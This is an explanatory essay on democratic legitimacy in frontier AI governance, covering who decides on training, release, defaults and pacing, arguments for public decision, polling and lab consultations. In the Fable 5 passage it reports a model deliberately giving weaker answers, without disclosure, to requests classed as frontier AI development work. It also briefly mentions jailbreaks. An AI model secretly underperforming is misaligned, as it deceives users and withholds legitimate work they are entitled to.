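# Democratic legitimacy in AI governance and the exclusion of states that build frontier models

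## Who decides about frontier AI now, and what democratic legitimacy means

Democratic legitimacy in AI governance concerns who may rightfully make decisions about artificial intelligence that bind other people, and whether those people have an equal say in them. The question is most pressing for frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability so far. Only a few companies, called labs, train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. Many scholars and officials, and the heads of the largest labs, say that democratically accountable institutions should make the most consequential decisions about AI. That standard excludes undemocratic governments, including the government of China, which is a frontier-building state, meaning a state where labs develop frontier or near-frontier models.

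### Who decides today

Five decisions come up again and again in the debate, and in nearly every case a lab has the first word.

| Decision | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run, the computation that produces a new model | The lab | The lab, which must notify the European Commission once a model passes a compute threshold | The lab, within the limits of the chips it can get |
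| Releasing the model | The lab, with a voluntary government preview; the executive branch can step in | The lab; the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw a model | The lab, once a public-facing service has passed a state security assessment |
| Setting default values: what the model refuses and how it treats contested subjects when nobody has told it otherwise | The lab | The lab, under general law | The lab, within state content rules that demand "core socialist values" |
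| Opening the model to an army | The lab and the Pentagon, by contract | The lab and each national defence ministry; the AI Act exempts purely military systems | The lab and the army, which the Communist Party commands |
| Slowing development | Each lab for itself | Each lab for itself | Each lab for itself, unless the state orders otherwise |

The European entries follow the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Chinese entries on release and default values follow the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Officials can also pressure companies in ways not written in any statute, and Chinese officials have more room to do so.

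In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He also stresses that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. Events in the United States in June 2026 support both claims.

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that tells agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary review of frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". A lab may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before giving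 it to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorize a mandatory licence or clearance.

American labs decide whether to release their models, but the executive branch can overrule them, even without a licensing system. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export control directive, according to *Grounded*, a commentator's newsletter post. He ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not guarantee that it would correctly identify which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The government said it was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. *US orders Anthropic to shut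 down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the action disproportionate.

The same launch gives an example of default values. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page system card that Fable 5 would, without telling the user, give deliberately weaker answers to requests it classified as work on building frontier language models. A system card is the document in which a lab describes a model's tests and safeguards. Developers found the behaviour within hours and protested. Anthropic apologized within two days and promised to make the downgrade visible, but kept the restriction, according to *Grounded*. A private company wrote the rule and then amended it because its customers were angry.

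Military use of a frontier model depends on bargaining between the lab and the government, unless the lab publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US Department of Defense not to use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance, and Chesterman describes the public quarrel that followed. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs publish their weights. An army that can download a model has little need of a contract, so a lab's decision to release the weights largely determines whether armies can use the model.

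No public authority in the three jurisdictions sets a general pace for development. Six American companies signed a set of safety commitments, the White House Accord, in September 2026, but it leaves in place what Duball calls a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The US government has its strongest influence on pace abroad, where its export controls on advanced chips limit the computing power that developers can buy. Those controls also depend on who holds office. The Biden administration added controls on the weights of certain closed models in January 2025, and its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

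### Two senses of legitimacy and three sources

Legitimacy in the normative sense is the right to make decisions that bind others. In the sociological sense, it is the belief among those bound that the decision-maker has that right. Surveys can measure this belief, but they can't settle philosophical arguments about the right. The two often diverge. For example, a lab might be widely trusted but have no right to set rules for the countries where its users live, and a parliament might have the right to pass an AI law that most citizens resent.

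Writers on AI do not always say which sense they mean. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) describe legitimacy as acceptance that a decision-making process was fair and well considered, which people can grant even when they think the decision was wrong. This is closer to the belief than to the right, but the word "fair" still raises the normative question of whether the process deserved that acceptance.

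Democratic legitimacy comes from a process in which those bound by a decision have an equal say, directly or through representatives they can remove. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) divides this ideal into access and exercise. Access means that the people affected have a say in the decision, which may require participation, deliberation and political equality. Exercise means that the decision is then applied appropriately, which may require effectiveness, transparency and accountability. A standard should test both, because a government that wins a fair election and then rules by secret decree could pass a test of access alone.

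Political scientists distinguish between input legitimacy (who had a say in a decision), throughput legitimacy (whether outsiders could see and contest the procedure) and output legitimacy (the results). The American framework for reviewing frontier models before release is a useful test case because it performs differently on each.

On the input side, voters elected the president who ordered the framework and can replace his party, but few people below him had a say in it. According to a single unnamed source quoted in Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser who by then worked outside the White House, secured the voluntary form and the shorter 30-day window while others pushed for a mandatory review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies got to read the text once it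 was drafted, while open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, largely did not.

The framework does worse on procedure. The administration finalized it in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, when a coalition of groups from left and right was calling for its publication, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The benchmark behind it is secret by design. A designation would also be hard to contest, because the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. A developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged a model would have to sue under some other law. Tallberg and colleagues treat public access to governing documents as a means to accountability, which they class as an outcome of democracy rather than a feature of its procedure. For someone drafting a standard, that classification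 matters less than whether people can get the documents.

Results are harder to judge. The review succeeds if it catches dangerous cyber capabilities early without needlessly holding back useful models, but outsiders cannot check either while the threshold and the test scores stay classified. Voters tolerate expert bodies such as central banks whose deliberations they barely follow, but a central bank works towards a published aim and the public sees the inflation figures. The comparison therefore gives limited support to people who would justify the review by its results alone. With frontier models, people disagree about the aim itself, and Seger and colleagues list the acceptable level of risk among the normative questions on which answers vary with culture and priorities. A secret panel can measure a risk well, but it cannot work out from the measurement how much risk other people ought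 to bear.

### Governmental, participatory, democratic

The framework also shows that control over AI can be governmental without being fully democratic. Public officials made it under the authority of an elected president, which gives it a weak democratic basis, but Congress did not vote on it and citizens could not read it. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is even less democratic. It acts for the state and has legal powers over which AI services reach the public, yet Chinese voters cannot remove the people who direct it. Both would meet a standard that requires only government rather than private control.

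Google and the EU have each declared that AI should not reinforce biases. Tallberg and colleagues argue that the democratic legitimacy of such a rule may depend greatly on what kind of body issues it and on what authority. Google's board can drop its version on its own, while changing an EU law requires the agreement of the Council and an elected parliament.

Many people can take part in a consultation or assembly without deciding anything. Open consultations tend to draw people who choose to take part, and Seger and colleagues conclude that the outputs may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy because nobody selected the participants to represent everyone else. They see more promise in assemblies whose members are chosen by lot from the whole affected population and advised by experts. Meta has run such assemblies, first as national and transnational pilots and later on a near-global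 scale. Choosing members by lot solves the self-selection problem, but the assembly only gives advice unless the company that convened it commits beforehand to follow its verdict.

The verb "democratize" adds to the muddle, because labs use it for things that have little to do with voting. Seger and colleagues separate four meanings:

- Democratizing use, or access, means letting more people use AI systems, as Microsoft promised when it spoke of taking AI out of the ivory tower.
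- Democratizing development means letting more people build and modify them. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to download and adapt, partly on the argument that nobody knows better than the Vietnamese what suits people in Vietnam.
- Democratizing profits means spreading the money, for instance through taxation or through a promise by firms to give away part of any extraordinary windfall.
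- Democratizing governance means spreading influence over the decisions themselves, including the decision whether access ought to be wide at all.

These aims can conflict. A tool for discovering drugs can also find new toxins, and few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from having it. A public that understood this might well vote to restrict access, which would democratize governance while restricting use. Seger and colleagues therefore give governance priority and hold that wider access is good when the people affected would choose it. The point applies to both Chinese and Western open-weight releases. Such a release makes a model widely available, but the lab still decides to publish it on everyone's behalf, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

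### The exclusion problem

In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, for what purposes and within what limits. It says these decisions should not be made by "regimes unaccountable to their populations" or "a small group of private actors".

Read strictly, this covers government use, not training runs or release dates. But the reasoning behind it applies more widely. If a handful of executives have no standing to decide how a ministry uses a powerful model, their authority to decide when the whole world gets one also needs a justification. A lab can answer that launching products is what companies do, but whether that answer holds depends on the decision in question.

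OpenAI applies the standard to itself up to a point. It concedes that it "is not elected", and it leaves hard trade-offs over force and privacy to governments that answer to their publics and keep to the rule of law. In the same document, it also lists what it will not support, including mass domestic surveillance and decisions to use force without appropriate human judgment. Here a private actor limits what an elected government can do with its model. This is defensible in a crowded market, because any seller may decline a sale and the buyer can go elsewhere, but the defence weakens as the number of frontier labs shrinks.

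The sentence disqualifies private companies and undemocratic governments because the people bound by their decisions cannot remove them. Private labs build the frontier models. Most undemocratic governments don't build such models, but China's has authority over labs whose models come close to the frontier. Very few democratic governments have a frontier lab on their territory, and they also lack much of the knowledge they would need to govern the technology. OpenAI acknowledges this when it offers to help regulators, courts and lawmakers build the understanding they need, so a company disqualified by the standard would be training the institutions meant to decide. The exclusion problem is that reserving decisions for democratic institutions withholds authority from the companies that build the technology and from one of the few governments with direct power over such companies.

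The problem affects how well rules work, because a rule made without China does not apply to the models that Chinese labs train. Tallberg and colleagues warn that states with laxer rules may gain a competitive edge and lead other states to loosen theirs. Governments also have trouble regulating labs through international agreements. Chesterman points out that in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN member states committed themselves to bring their technology laws into line with human rights, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

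Excluding a government that does not represent its people bears on legitimacy because that government may still be the only body that speaks for them abroad, and excluding it gives them no other voice. People in democracies can also lack a voice in decisions about frontier AI. Seger and colleagues observe that existing democratic institutions can handle only decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies, and decisions about frontier models rarely do. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, the order covered French and Indian users as well as Chinese ones, none of whom could vote for or against the administration that issued it.

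## Which AI decisions should be public, and why

Anyone who wants democratic institutions to make the most consequential decisions about AI has to choose which decisions those are. A parliament has no reason to vote on the wording of a chatbot's greeting. Deciding whether a company may release a model that can break into a bank's computers is more serious, and many decisions fall in between.

### Five arguments for public decision

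*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) groups the usual justifications of democracy under three aims: making the use of power legitimate, spreading power in a way that respects people's moral equality and prevents domination, and reaching better decisions. Debates about AI also rely on two more practical arguments, one about third parties and one about opting out.

The argument from third parties concerns externalities, the costs and benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the decision-maker.

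- Premise 1: Some of a lab's decisions bring large costs or benefits to people who are neither its owners nor its customers.
- Premise 2: A lab that neither pays those costs nor collects those benefits will give them too little weight.
- Premise 3: A body that answers to the people affected will weigh them better.
- Conclusion: Such a body should make those decisions.

An economist might accept the first two premises and still leave the decision with the lab, because a tax or a liability rule can make the lab pay for the harm it causes. Ovadya and colleagues respond similarly to the view that companies should simply maximize profit. They say this may benefit society if companies bear the costs they create, but making them do so generally takes government action. Liability also works badly for disasters, because a bankrupt company cannot compensate a whole country.

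The argument from exit starts from the fact that customers can usually walk away.

- Premise 1: Private power over people is easier to accept when they can escape it at a reasonable cost.
- Premise 2: Some AI decisions affect people who cannot escape them, whether or not they use AI.
- Conclusion: Those people should have a say in the decisions instead.

Some decisions about AI affect people who don't use it. For example, criminals can use an AI model to attack a bank that holds the money of someone who has never opened a chatbot. That person can't avoid the risk by refusing to use the product, the way a diner can avoid a restaurant. Such decisions should be public for the same reason that a town's council answers to residents for what goes into their water.

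The argument from domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, among others. On his account, a person is unfree when somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree.

- Premise 1: Unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives is wrong, even when the holder uses it well.
- Premise 2: A lab has such power if it can release a dangerous system, or withdraw one that people depend on, without anyone's permission.
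- Conclusion: The people subject to that power need a way to check it, however well the lab behaves.

If this is right, good character is no reason to leave a chief executive or a government in charge. But a court that can stop the lab might be a sufficient check without taking over the decision.

The argument from public justification has a long history in the work of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, Jürgen Habermas and others.

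- Premise 1: Whoever imposes a rule on other people owes them reasons they could accept.
- Premise 2: Some AI decisions amount to rules for a whole society.
- Premise 3: A benefit to the company's shareholders is not a reason of that kind.
- Conclusion: Such rules should come out of open public reasoning.

Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute because some AI decisions, such as a default setting that a user can change with one sentence, bind hardly anyone. Others plainly bind everyone, such as a law on whether AI agents can be legal persons, which is one of the examples Ovadya and colleagues give.

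The epistemic argument is about the quality of decisions.

- Premise 1: The facts and interests that bear on a hard decision are scattered among many people.
- Premise 2: A few people with similar training and the same financial stake tend to overlook the same things.
- Conclusion: A process with many informed judges whose interests differ is more likely to catch mistakes.

The simplest version is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each member of a group has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of 11 such people will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each member has only a 40% chance, a majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. The argument works only if people are reasonably well informed and do not all make the same mistake. A lab's leaders may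 know more than almost any citizen, but they share an employer and an interest in its share price, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

### Three conditions, applied to three decisions

Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process when three conditions hold:

- Externalities: the decision brings costs or benefits to third parties that the decision-maker does not bear.
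- No reasonable opt-out: the people affected cannot easily or reasonably avoid the effects.
- Sufficient impact: the effects are substantial enough to make up for the cost of the democratic process.

They offer these as broad considerations and deliberately leave open which decisions should be democratic. They also don't require a democratic process to belong to a government, so a company's own citizens' assembly could count.

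The condition on impact can be written roughly as *q × S > C*, where *S* is what is at stake in the decision, *q* is the chance that a public process turns a bad outcome into a good one, and *C* is the downside of the process, including delay. Ovadya and colleagues do not use this formula, and nobody could fill in the numbers precisely, but it helps identify which quantity people disagree about in a particular case.

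**A model's default tone.** A lab has to decide whether its model is chatty or terse when the user has expressed no preference. Most of the effect falls on the user, though a flattering model may also hurt users' families by encouraging bad decisions. Users can easily opt out by asking for a different tone or trying another product. The stakes are low and there is no correct answer for an assembly to find, so both *S* and *q* are small. The lab and its users can settle the matter between them.

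The answer is less clear when people cannot easily switch to another AI system. Ovadya and colleagues point out that switching is hard when companies build these systems into devices and services. They also list major changes to models that many people depend on, economically or emotionally, among the decisions that may belong to the public. A user who has confided in a model for a year loses something when its personality changes overnight, and a competitor's product will not replace it. There is also no sharp line between a model's tone and its treatment of contested subjects. If a default nudges the political views of many voters, it also affects citizens who never use the model.

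A lab should not decide alone whether to release a model with serious cyber capability, because the decision meets all three conditions. Attackers can use the model against hospitals and power companies that never bought it, so the lab collects the revenue while others bear much of the damage. A patient cannot opt out of the hospital's computer network. The potential harm is also large compared with the cost of a few weeks' review. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that his own company's Claude Mythos Preview revealed a potential for disruption of the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security.

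Holding a model back also has externalities, because defenders could have used it to find and repair weaknesses. The conditions help to identify who should weigh the risks of release against the risks of withholding, but they don't determine how much risk to accept or whether the public should act through a vote, an agency or an assembly. Ovadya and colleagues treat the need for an emergency response as a reason to give a democratic process less power. For decisions that are urgent but not emergencies, they suggest setting up a suitable process beforehand.

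**A training run meant to automate AI research.** Suppose a lab plans to train a model that can do most of the work of its own researchers. The training itself harms few people, and any large harm or benefit comes later, from the systems the model helps build. Amodei includes automated research among the risks he wants outside experts to test for, because it could accelerate the others. If the run greatly speeds up AI progress, nobody will be able to opt out of the consequences, but if it only produces a slightly better coding assistant, there may be very little to opt out of. People whose estimates of *S* differ by a factor of a thousand will disagree about whether the public should decide, and the lab has most of the evidence about which estimate is right.

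Ovadya and colleagues mention decisions that significantly accelerate or shift society's course relative to the alternatives. This is hard to apply to a single training run, because the lab can reply that a competitor would carry out the same run a few months later, so its own decision makes little difference. Every lab can make this argument, and it may be true each time, even though the runs together change a great deal. Applying the conditions to a rule that covers all such runs avoids the problem. If the rule binds only some labs, those labs can still make the argument in part.

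The formula does support requiring labs to notify a public authority before such a run. Notice is a small burden, so it can be worthwhile even if the chance of a dramatic result is small. A public veto would cause far more delay and lose more of the benefits, and the case for it depends much more on the disputed forecast. Notice has to come before the run because a lab can use a research model internally for months without ever releasing it.

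### What the labs concede

Some lab leaders accept part of this case. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's leaders argued for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and of decisions to deploy them. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, with individual users free to choose within those limits. On defaults, they went further than the three conditions require. They admitted they did not know how to design a mechanism for making these decisions democratically. They also wanted to exempt models below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits.

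In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that the key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". The word "just" leaves the labs a share of the decisions, and he does not say which decisions are key. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that governments, workers, researchers, civil society, independent experts and the public should shape the future of AI, rather than any one company. This is weaker than saying these groups should make the decisions, since a company can consult all of them and then do what it had planned.

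OpenAI published that statement partly to answer questions about Leading the Future, an outside political group that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had supported. The company said that they acted in a personal capacity and that it had not given money to candidates or to super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums. Wanting the public to decide is consistent with trying to influence its decision, but people with a large stake in the outcome can also afford to spend more on influencing it than most of the public can.

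Amodei makes a different concession when he worries that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". His examples of companies that became too powerful are the trusts of America's Gilded Age and the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state. He wants checks on both governments and companies, including internal ones such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. This is close to the argument from domination, since he wants to limit whoever holds the power rather than transfer all of it to the government.

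These statements go against the companies' interest in keeping control, so they carry some weight as admissions. But none commits a lab to obeying a public decision it dislikes.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work and public decisions can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to a leading competitor setting the pace. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, that the proposals all benefit it, and that it can revise them when they get in its way.

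Karpf's main example is the plan to give outside evaluators desks and employee-like access at each lab. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators paid a fraction of that to end up applying for jobs at the company they monitor. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) makes a similar point about the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up with their own money. The companies say they modelled it on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, but it has no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the public agency that oversees the brokerage body.

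Karpf exaggerates when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's June essay calls for binding rules and a government power to block releases. Amodei still has a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to have somebody else decide on his proposals, but it does not show that the proposals are wrong.

### What the public says about who should decide

American pollsters have asked the public this question in several ways. The main surveys are *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026); *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025); a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025); and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026).

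| Survey | Sample and dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | As increasingly capable systems are developed, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" was the most common answer; among those who chose an institution, over half chose a multinational or a public-private partnership |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations led; technology companies came fourth |
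| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Who should oversee AI (paraphrase) | Technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11%; about one in ten wanted no regulation |
| CBS News | 2,051 US adults, 16–18 September 2026 | Who should manage AI (paraphrase) | Companies and government together |

The wording makes a large difference. In the Fox News poll, the technology industry came first, but it was the only private option alongside three public bodies, which together drew 61%. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust to operate AI systems, but someone might reasonably want a company to run a model and a government to regulate it. They interpreted "none of the above" as having no opinion, though it could also mean distrust of every option. The Bryson Gillette survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for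 stricter control of advanced AI. Its respondents read about the benefits and risks of advanced AI during the interview.

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans did not want the labs to decide alone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A Korean news report on the same poll, 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, says that the poll interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and that 74% did not trust the companies' leaders.

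Americans did not agree to the same extent about who should take over. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. On handling AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. These polls are evidence about sociological legitimacy, and only among Americans.

### The case against public decision

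**Governments lack expertise.** Labs know more than regulators about what their models can do, and much of that knowledge stays inside the labs. Amodei cites Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He also says Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety rules showed that a fixed list of requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such a list much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

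Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts should not make technical decisions. But they point out that many AI decisions involve values, and that citizens' assemblies advised by experts have reached informed decisions on similarly complex problems. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts work out how to implement them. This division is helpful, but few decisions are purely technical or purely about values. A limit on a model's cyber capability, for example, depends both on what the tests measure and on how much danger people will tolerate. Regulators also need experts of their own, and the salary gap that worries Karpf would make it hard for any public agency to keep them.

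Legislatures are slow compared with AI development. Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei writes that AI models now do most of the programming at the big AI companies, although four years earlier they could hardly produce one line that made sense.

However, a legislature can give an agency standing powers, as it does in aviation, instead of making each decision itself. The agency can then act within days. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 three days after its launch. That order lacked a published procedure, which lawmakers can write in advance. Ovadya and colleagues also suggest committing beforehand to start a binding democratic process whenever a specified event occurs.

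They are less convincing on a related worry, that democratic procedures would let undemocratic countries get ahead. They reply that governing AI democratically puts into practice the values the race is supposed to protect, and that better decisions may even speed up innovation. That does little to reassure someone who expects a few months' lead to be decisive.

**Voters are poorly informed about AI.** Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and only 24% scored in the top group. Just under half correctly assessed AI's ability to deceive people. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a misinformed majority could do worse than a single competent expert.

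Some of the evidence suggests that better-informed people want more public control. In the same survey, 72% of the top-scoring group thought the danger of AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, compared with 56% of the lowest-scoring group. The lowest-scoring group was also the only one whose first choice to decide on development was technology companies. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test gave credit for recognizing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, and people who believe that will worry more. Also, 52% of respondents who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development.

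People without expertise in AI can learn about a decision before making it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, found that majorities of both parties took seriously the argument that regulation may harm innovation and still favoured five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. This suggests that their support for regulation can withstand an argument against it, though considering the argument does not make them experts.

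**Regulators can be captured**, meaning that the industry they supervise comes to control them. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, attacks Amodei's call for mandatory safety testing and compares it to letting makers of new drugs design an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Karpf, a critic of the industry, also thinks that letting the labs shape the rules is a mistake.

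A regulator captured by the labs can be worse than none, because it can use the force of law to keep competitors out. But leaving decisions to the labs openly gives them much of the control they would gain covertly through capture. Whether the risk of capture is worth taking depends on how much competition already restrains the labs, and it may not restrain them much when only a few companies can train frontier models. Published criteria, independent funding and a right of appeal for small developers would reduce the risk but not remove it.

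**Private ownership is a check on the state.** This objection is stronger than the others when a government wants to use AI itself. Amodei warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and that AI could infer every citizen's private thoughts from widely available data. A company that owns the model can refuse the government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. If the state controlled every frontier model, no one outside the state could refuse. Ovadya and colleagues also acknowledge that governments may be undemocratic and that politicians may try to entrench their own power.

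Austin reports that, in the weeks before the White House Accord, President Trump warned the labs that they could face criminal and regulatory action if they slowed down. Because so many Americans supported safety standards, giving the executive more control would not have brought policy closer to the public's wishes in that case.

But the same episode shows that a private check is fragile. A company under that kind of threat may give way, and its managers can abandon a principle without asking anyone. Courts and legislation that limit what the state may do with AI, whoever owns it, protect citizens more firmly. Public decision-making also doesn't require state ownership. A legislature can let an agency stop a dangerous release without letting the government order one or take over the model for its own use.

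## How to tell whether a decision process is democratic

Neither government control nor public participation makes a decision democratic by itself. Anyone drafting a standard that reserves decisions for democratic institutions needs a way to test whether a process is democratic, even when its organizers say it is.

### Five questions

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

- Agenda: who decides which matters come up, when, and with which options?
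- Participation: who takes part, and how did they get their place?
- Binding force: must the lab or government carry out the result, or can it set the result aside?
- Contestation: can people who object learn the reasons and challenge the decision before a body that did not make it?
- Removal: can the people bound by a bad decision dismiss or punish whoever is responsible for it?

The political scientist Robert Dahl listed control of the agenda as one criterion of a democratic process. A lab can ask 1,000 people how its chatbot should discuss religion without ever asking them whether to release its next model. Even if the participants represent the public perfectly and discuss the question well, the lab still makes the more important decision itself.

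Binding force is not enough either, since the rules of China's internet regulator are binding too.

Some respected institutions do badly on one of the questions. Nobody can dismiss a jury for a bad verdict, for example, but people accept this because a higher court can hear an appeal and a legislature can change the jury system. When nobody can remove a body's members, it helps to ask who created the body and who can change its powers. Counting the favourable answers would be misleading. A weak answer on removal matters less if a court can correct the decision, but a process that binds nobody is only advice, however well it does on the other questions.

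### The Democracy Levels scale

Ovadya and colleagues offer a six-level scale that measures how much power has moved from a unilateral authority to a democratic process. "Unilateral authority" is their term for a lab, agency or other body that can decide within some area without anyone's approval. A democratic process needs a remit, which states the question to settle, and a constituent population, the people whom the participants represent. Ovadya and colleagues illustrate the levels with rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

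| Level | What the democratic process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The lab writes them |
| 1 | Informs | Participants make recommendations when the lab asks, and the lab turns them into rules as it sees fit |
| 2 | Specifies | Participants write finished rules, which take effect unless the lab amends or vetoes them on grounds it fixed beforehand |
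| 3 | Binds | The rules take effect without a veto, unless a procedure agreed beforehand finds them unworkable |
| 4 | Starts automatically | The lab has committed to hold a binding process whenever a set condition occurs, such as a plan to deploy a new model |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes run |

At level 1, the advice has no effect unless the lab acts on it. Level 2 reverses this default, so the rules take effect unless the lab objects. The lab must object on grounds that outsiders can compare with what it promised.

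The levels resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in steps from the driver to the machine. A lab can be at different levels for different decisions. For example, it might give a public process a limited say over releases (level 2) and much more power over the document that describes how its models should behave (level 4). It can also hand over power temporarily, such as for two years or until a model passes a certain benchmark.

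A higher level isn't always better, because a binding result commits everyone to a bad decision if the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess how good a process is separately from its level, under three headings. Process quality covers whether participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. Delegation covers whether the authority has promised to comply and whether it has the legal and technical means to bind itself. Trust covers whether the public knows about the process, takes part in it and accepts it, and whether outside watchdogs monitor it.

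Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts, shows why both measures are necessary. Ovadya and colleagues put its rulings on posts at level 4, because they routinely bind Meta, and its broader opinions on policy at only level 1. But Meta did not design the board to represent its users, so a great deal of power has moved from the company to a panel rather than to the public.

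Of the five questions, levels 1 to 3 deal with the one about binding force, and levels 4 and 5 with the one about the agenda. The scale covers removal less fully, since its accountability criterion concerns oversight and outside watchdogs rather than the power to dismiss anyone. It is also awkward to apply to an authority that voters elected. A defence secretary who makes a decision alone under an elected president is at level 0 for that decision, but he is also part of a larger democratic system.

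### Consultations run by labs

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles, and it wanted to see what the public would put in one. A roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults proposed principles on Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

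The organizers merged duplicate statements and reworded the most widely supported ones for use in training. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a research model on the public version and compared it with a similar model trained on the company's constitution. The first model showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two scored similarly in language and mathematics.

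The exercise had a small effect on the product. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model it deployed. They tentatively grade the exercise as a move from level 0 to level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. It could have reached level 3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt them.

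OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* programme, also from 2023, gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways to find out how the public wants AI to behave. The methods ranged from structured deliberation to community red-teaming, in which members of a community look for a model's faults. Because the programme tested methods, it did not produce a single public verdict that OpenAI could obey or reject. In 2025 the company surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries and amended parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. This was also level 1, because OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the answers suggested and declined others.

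Meta's Community Forums use deliberative polling. Participants answer a questionnaire, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again, so the organizers can see how informed discussion changes their opinions. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a forum on generative AI with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that draw on past conversations or behave like humans, as long as users know about it.

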